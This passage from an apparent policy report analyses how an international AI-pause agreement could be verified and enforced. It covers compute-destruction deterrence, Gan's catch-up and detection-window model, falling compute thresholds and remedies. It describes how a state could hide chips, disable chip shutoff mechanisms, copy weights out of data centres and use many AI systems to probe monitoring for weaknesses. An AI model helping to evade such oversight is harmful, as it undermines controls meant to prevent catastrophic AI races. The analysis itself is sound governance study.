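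In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely the whole argument is to hold. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or strikes, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

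These are one person's guesses, and they concern a race between large, fairly visible projects. For a covert run, the total would also have to be multiplied by the chance of finding the site in time. A 50% chance would lower it to about 13%. But a treaty could raise some of the other probabilities, because the partners would have agreed beforehand that the run was illegal.

### Data centres that the other side can destroy

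The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make declared data centres much easier to attack. The United States would build almost all its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada, close to the United States. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If China detected an American violation, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could respond to a Chinese violation in the same way. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

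The locations are meant to prevent a fight over the chips. The United States couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China for long, but could wreck the equipment before leaving so that China couldn't capture it. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage" elsewhere, to fall back on if the agreement collapsed. If the data centres were further away, each side might try to seize or defend them, or decide that destroying them wasn't worthwhile.

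The scheme matters because Plan A lets the number of chips grow enormously while limiting improvements in algorithms. In July 2026, Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that these chips would make a breakdown of the agreement far more dangerous. A country that broke the agreement and let AI systems do its AI research would have much more computing capacity for them than it would have had without it.

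His estimate uses the AI Futures Project's own figures. Total computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases would make it about 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. By 2040, after another 100-fold increase, it would take less than a day.

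The fivefold figure is uncertain, especially over such large increases, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Davidson also accepts that the extra speed would matter little if an explosion were already almost certain to be catastrophic. It would matter more if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion. Even a fivefold speed-up would shorten a year to about ten weeks, leaving little time for the disputes that usually follow an accusation.

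Davidson doubts that the other side could detect a violation quickly enough. A delay of several days could be too long in 2033, and a violator might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. It could also keep copying its latest weights and research out of the data centres, so it would still have a head start after losing the chips. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help find such weaknesses, although people trying to improve the monitoring would need the same help.

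Destroying the chips might also take too long. The violator could prepare to disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. It might already have disabled the mechanism that stops chips when the encrypted messages cease. Keeping each country's forces far from its own data centres would help, but this is harder to arrange with more than two powers. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy those within its reach.

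Davidson is most worried that the other side would choose not to attack. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear strikes would also protect a country that broke the agreement. If China destroyed American data centres to stop a covert run, the United States would destroy China's. China would suffer an immediate economic loss and might still face an American lead from the copied weights.

China would also lose more than the United States in relative terms. Davidson cites a plan for 2040 in which the United States has 35% of computing capacity and China has 20%, with the rest elsewhere. The reserves would be divided as capacity was before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%. Carrying out the threat would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. This would make sense for China only if it believed that an American intelligence explosion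 threatened everyone, including the Americans.

The damage would extend well beyond data centres. If chip factories and robots survived, the violator could quickly rebuild, so Plan A would put them within the rival's reach too. By the 2030s, these factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying entire industries.

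One possible fix he mentions is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the delay and the temptation to back down, but also the last chance to notice a mistake. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have almost a 10% chance of destroying much of the world economy by mistake within a decade.

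Davidson would rather start by halting the growth in chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, since governments could add chips later but would struggle to give them up. He acknowledges that algorithms could leak to covert projects. He suggests reducing this risk by improving security, favoring algorithms that need very large numbers of chips, and designing legitimate software to run badly on the kinds of chips a covert project is likely to have.

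A violator would keep its hidden chips on its own territory, where it could defend them, rather than in Mongolia or Canada. It would also choose chips that worked without messages from its rival. The partners would still have to find the site and then decide whether to attack the violator's homeland.

Destroying the declared data centres could strengthen a covert project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, 500,000 hidden chips would be about 1/400 of the world's capacity before the deal, and about 1/40,000 after that capacity grew 100-fold. If both sides then destroyed everything except their reserves, the hidden chips would again be about 1/400 of what remained, and the agreement that had made them illegal would be over.

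## How the time left to respond changes over the life of an agreement

A response that is fast enough when an agreement begins may be too slow two years later, even if nobody has hidden any more chips. Gan models a pause between two AI powers to calculate how quickly the time to respond shrinks and when the parties would stop finding the agreement worthwhile.

### A paused leader and a follower that cheats

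In Gan's example, two countries stop developing more capable AI but continue their safety research. The leader is six months ahead. The follower then resumes development in secret, and the leader stays paused until it finds out or the pause ends on schedule. If it finds out, it responds by restarting its own development rather than by raiding a data centre. The deadline for restarting is the day the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped.

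Both countries go on installing chips during the pause, so their computing capacity K grows:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(g × t)

research capacity = (x × K(t))^ε

K₀ is the starting capacity, t is the time in months, g is the growth rate and x is the share of capacity that goes to research. Gan sets g to ln 2 / 6, which doubles capacity every six months. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times as many chips only double the speed of research, and research speed therefore doubles once a year.

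The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion:

monthly progress = a × e^(γ × t) × φ + δ × (F − F_B)

- F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. On Gan's scale, AI at 0 can automate machine learning engineering and AI at 1 surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader pauses at 0, when the follower is at −0.058.
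- a is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, 0.0016 a month.
- γ is the growth rate of research capacity, ln 2 / 12.
- φ is the help that AI gives to research. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1 but stays close to 1 while the follower is catching up.
- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6%.

In the first month, diffusion adds about 0.006 and the follower's own research 0.0014. At that pace the follower would catch up in less than eight months, but it takes 12 because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Gan assumed the 12 months, taking that figure and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project and choosing a and δ to fit them.

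In the model, the longer the follower complies before cheating, the faster it catches up. If it starts cheating after one year, its research capacity has doubled and it catches up in 8.61 months. After two years, it catches up in 5.74 months. Extending the same equations to the five years that Plan A's pause would last gives a catch-up time of about a month.

The leader is still ahead when it restarts if:

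min(D + L, R) < catch-up time

The leader's exposure is the shorter of D + L and R, where D is the detection delay, L is the time the leader needs to restart after the alarm, and R is the time left in the agreed pause.

Suppose a 24-month pause requires the parties to detect any violation within a year, which is how long the follower would need to catch up at the start. The follower cheats in month 12, and the leader detects it ten months later. This meets the requirement, but the follower caught up in the middle of month 20 and has been ahead for about six weeks. If the follower had cheated on the first day, the same ten-month delay would have left the leader two months to restart.

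### What monitoring is worth to each side

Timely detection helps only if both countries are willing to pay for it. Gan assigns each country a payoff for four outcomes: 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1.0 for an open race, 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances, and 3.2 for advancing secretly without a response. If the other country catches the cheater in time and restarts its own development, the cheater returns to the open race.

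Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from cooperating. For a window of w months (the catch-up time minus L), the detection rate must therefore be at least 0.383 / w per month. In Gan's example, each percentage point of monthly detection rate lowers each country's payoff by 0.27. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a detection rate above 5.6% a month. The window must then be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

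| Month of the pause | Window | Detection rate needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 3.2% a month | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 3.7% | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 4.5% | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 5.4% | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 6.7% | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, when cooperation stops being worthwhile. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The dates in the table are for a leader that can restart immediately. If the leader needs two months, close to the 60-day response in the earlier examples, cooperation stops being worthwhile earlier, at month 10.9.

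These detection rates are surprisingly low. The 4% a month implied by investigations of chip smuggling would be enough to deter cheating for about the first eight months. But Gan's rates are those that make cheating unattractive to a government that weighs the odds. If the chance of detection were at the lowest rate that deters, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two would never reach an agreement at Gan's standard cost, but they could at half that cost, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

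If the rivals have equal capability, a secret advance puts the violator ahead on the first day. How long they cooperate then depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Gan finds that cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but never begins if six months is enough.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan presents the dates as illustrations, and they vary a lot with the inputs, especially computing capacity and the cost of monitoring. If capacity doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

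Doubling every six months looks fast compared with Epoch AI's estimate that the capacity of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year. At that slower rate, research capacity would take nearly 29 months to grow as much as it does by month 18.9 in Gan's example. Cooperation could then plausibly last more than two years.

The values of the four outcomes are harder to defend, because there is no evidence for how much weight each country gives to survival and control. Gan assumes each side would end up with half the control after an open race. If the leader expected 60%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would be worthwhile only until month 2.9.

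His assumed risks of catastrophe are also lower than those in the scenario he borrows from, where a race by both countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the agreement is worthwhile only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only days.

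The model also assumes that everyone knows the size of the capability gap. If the gap is a third smaller than the parties believe, Gan's equations give an initial catch-up time of about 10 months instead of 12, and cooperation ends around month 12. Partners that judged a rival's position from published models could easily make an error of that size.

A leader that is overtaken may still win. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out a full 36-month pause, the follower would pass the leader but then have nobody to learn from. The leader would restart and still be first to reach 1 on Gan's scale, in month 39.6. His deadline is therefore right only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for cyberattacks.

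### A growing declared stock and a fixed hidden one

Gan's follower cheats using its ordinary national AI programme, which gets more chips every month, but a hidden stock grows only if the violator diverts more chips. If algorithms didn't improve either, 10,000 hidden H100s would take 289 days to complete the reference run in any year of the agreement, and the partners would always have the same time to respond.

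Better algorithms shorten the time left to respond. The table shows the longest detection delay that still leaves 60 days to respond, both for Gan's follower and for a run on 10,000 hidden chips that produces a model as capable as the one the reference run would produce today.

| Violation begins | Gan's follower | Hidden chips, no progress in algorithms | Hidden chips, 1.5-fold a year | Hidden chips, 3-fold a year |
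|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 305 days | 229 days | 229 days | 229 days |
| After 1 year | 202 days | 229 days | 133 days | 36 days |
| After 2 years | 115 days | 229 days | 69 days | Too late even if detected at once |

Gan's central result applies here too. A detection standard fixed on the first day becomes too lenient, even though the two sides look exactly as far apart as before. His dates depend on growth in chips that a hidden project may not get, so they don't apply here. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, his catch-up time happens to fall about as fast as the training time on a fixed stock of chips. If they improve threefold a year, the hidden stock becomes the more urgent problem within a year.

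His growth assumption fits declared chips much better. If a declared cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents doubled every six months, the time needed for the reference run would fall from 29 days to about a week after one year. Inspectors would then have to detect misuse within days, which might be possible with external sensors.

### Thresholds that have to fall

An agreement can lower its limits as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, and conclude that the size at which clusters need monitoring must fall by a factor of three each year. Applying that rate to the limits in the MIRI draft gives the following schedule.

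| Years after the start | Training prohibited above | Clusters registered above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | Less than 1 H100 |

A single Rubin chip, which counts as four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, would need registration after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues expect that, at this pace, any verification system that isn't draconian would last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

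Lowering the thresholds keeps the same capability prohibited, but the run that reaches it still gets shorter, so the partners don't gain time to respond. Lower thresholds help legally, because partners can object to a smaller cluster before anyone trains on it.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the search for hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail as the threshold falls. They call the level at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,000 after about two years, and a site of that size has cooling equipment like a supermarket's. Inspectors can still cut the power to a known site at any threshold and track new chips from the factory in any quantity, though both become more expensive. Secret chip factories might become feasible at very low thresholds, but they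 would still be larger than the data centres that inspectors had to find.

They also point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the partners only have to find the chips that were hidden when the agreement began. Investigators then have a fixed number of sites to find, but each site becomes more useful to the violator as algorithms improve. At a detection rate of 4% a month, the partners would have a 62% chance of finding a given site within two years. The chance would be lower if the violator left the chips switched off.

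A regular schedule of reductions also assumes regular progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. A discovery of that size would shorten the 289-day run to 40 days, and partners who needed 60 days to respond would lose their entire margin at once. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer a question. Lowering the training threshold would not cover those gains.

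The parties therefore need a way to change the limits between scheduled reductions. Baker's advice in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) centres on quick detection and rules that keep up with the technology. That favours the small council in the MIRI draft over a treaty that every party would have to ratify again after each change.

### What each remedy changes

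The remedies act on different parts of the timeline, so a remedy that works well against one kind of violation may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on Gan's follower | Effect on 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection | Detection delay | Affordable to month 31.8 at half the cost | Helps only if inspectors can find the site |
| Pre-agreed responses | Response time | Each month saved adds about four months of cooperation | Each day saved allows another day for detection |
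| Cap on chips | Growth in computing capacity | Catch-up time stays at about 15 months | None on chips already hidden |
| Research limits | How fast algorithms improve | Catch-up takes 14.9 months if diffusion halves | After two years, 129 days of training at 1.5-fold progress instead of 32 at threefold |
| Lower thresholds | What counts as a violation | None | Earlier grounds to act |
| Planned expiry | How long the leader stays paused | No detection needed for a pause just under a year | None if the model itself is the danger |

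More inspection is the obvious remedy, but the amount required keeps rising. To deter Gan's follower, the detection rate has to double between the start of the pause and month 24. The number of visits is also a poor measure of what inspectors can learn, since one unannounced check of a site's chips would be worth more than a weekly visit to its reception desk. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to measure the intensity of verification in arms control, stresses that verification tools are not equally good.

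Agreeing on a response in advance may bring the most benefit for the effort, because it needs no new technology and helps against both kinds of violation. Daley writes that a regime that detects a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants a rapid challenge process and penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection and then the loss of market access.

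A cap on chips would almost completely stop the catch-up time in Gan's model from shrinking. If the follower's capacity stopped growing when the pause began, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months. A cap introduced a year later would hold it at a little over 10 months. Davidson wants to halt growth in chips because a large stock makes any breakdown of the agreement faster.

A halt in chip production is practical because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Only two of the eight proposals they compare include production caps. Under a cap, permitted AI services would have to share a fixed number of chips, and the companies selling those services would lobby against the cap every year.

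For a fixed hidden stock of chips, research limits are the only remedy in the table that slows the fall in training time. Scher and colleagues think verification is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so intelligence agencies could track them and inspectors could interview them. Medium-sized training runs would use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research. Research limits would be much harder to check than the number of chips, since a researcher can work on an idea without leaving any physical trace.

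A planned end date protects the leader because the leader then resumes training whether or not it has detected cheating. In a 24-month pause, a follower that starts cheating after about month 17 cannot catch up before the leader resumes. If the parties instead used short pauses with a thorough check before each renewal, the first could last almost 12 months, but the second only 8.6 and the third about 6.5. Renewing without the check would remove the protection, because a follower that had cheated from the first day would be about to overtake the leader.

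Whether an agreement is replaced when it expires also depends on politics at the time. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, ended in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up, neither of which the negotiators could have planned for when they set the end date. The MIRI draft has no fixed end date and would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

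Gan also proposes that both countries commit to equal, verified safety research, which would leave these intervals unchanged but make the pause safer and therefore worth more to each country. They would then pay for more monitoring. In his example, this extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### Whether to plan for the worst case

A government could combine every pessimistic estimate by assuming a finished secret site, leaked algorithms, 4-bit training, no informers and rapid progress. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that good verification means avoiding this kind of worst-case thinking and planning. They note that governments find worst cases hardest to set aside when a technology could do the most harm. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and AI raises equally vivid fears of runaway superintelligence or a rival that crosses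 a critical threshold first.

Daley describes what this did to negotiations on a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice, because it depended on the geology, the construction work and what other signs the tester might give away. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to do the same with hypothetical ways to hide a training run.

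In Gan's example, suppose the parties tried to rule out the worst case by insisting on a 90% chance of catching a secret advance in time. They would need a detection rate of about 19% a month even at the start, when the window is longest. That is three and a half times the highest rate either country would accept, so they would refuse the agreement and race instead, even though both consider a race worse than an imperfect pause.

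The reason to plan cautiously is that the partners may not get a second chance. Scher and colleagues argue that once AI systems are able to take over, an alignment failure can't be undone, and researchers have only one chance to find out whether their methods work. A missed deadline would also make the agreement harder to enforce, because governments would have to control the running of a dangerous model as well as its training.

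Short training runs strengthen this argument, because inspectors who miss a 29-day run in the first month can't stop it in the third. Panda and McKeon draw on nuclear arms control, where violations usually took much longer to matter.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all pessimistic assumptions alike, when a violator can choose to make several of them true. If five conditions each had an independent one-in-five chance, all five would hold about once in 3,000 cases, and planning for them would be wasteful. That reasoning doesn't apply to conditions the violator chooses. A competent violator will train in the fastest format its chips support and finish its site before it starts, so partners should assume that it does. The violator doesn't control how much computation a dangerous capability needs or how fast algorithms will improve. For those, the partners can use a range of estimates,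 accept some risk at the pessimistic end, and tighten the limits when new evidence arrives.
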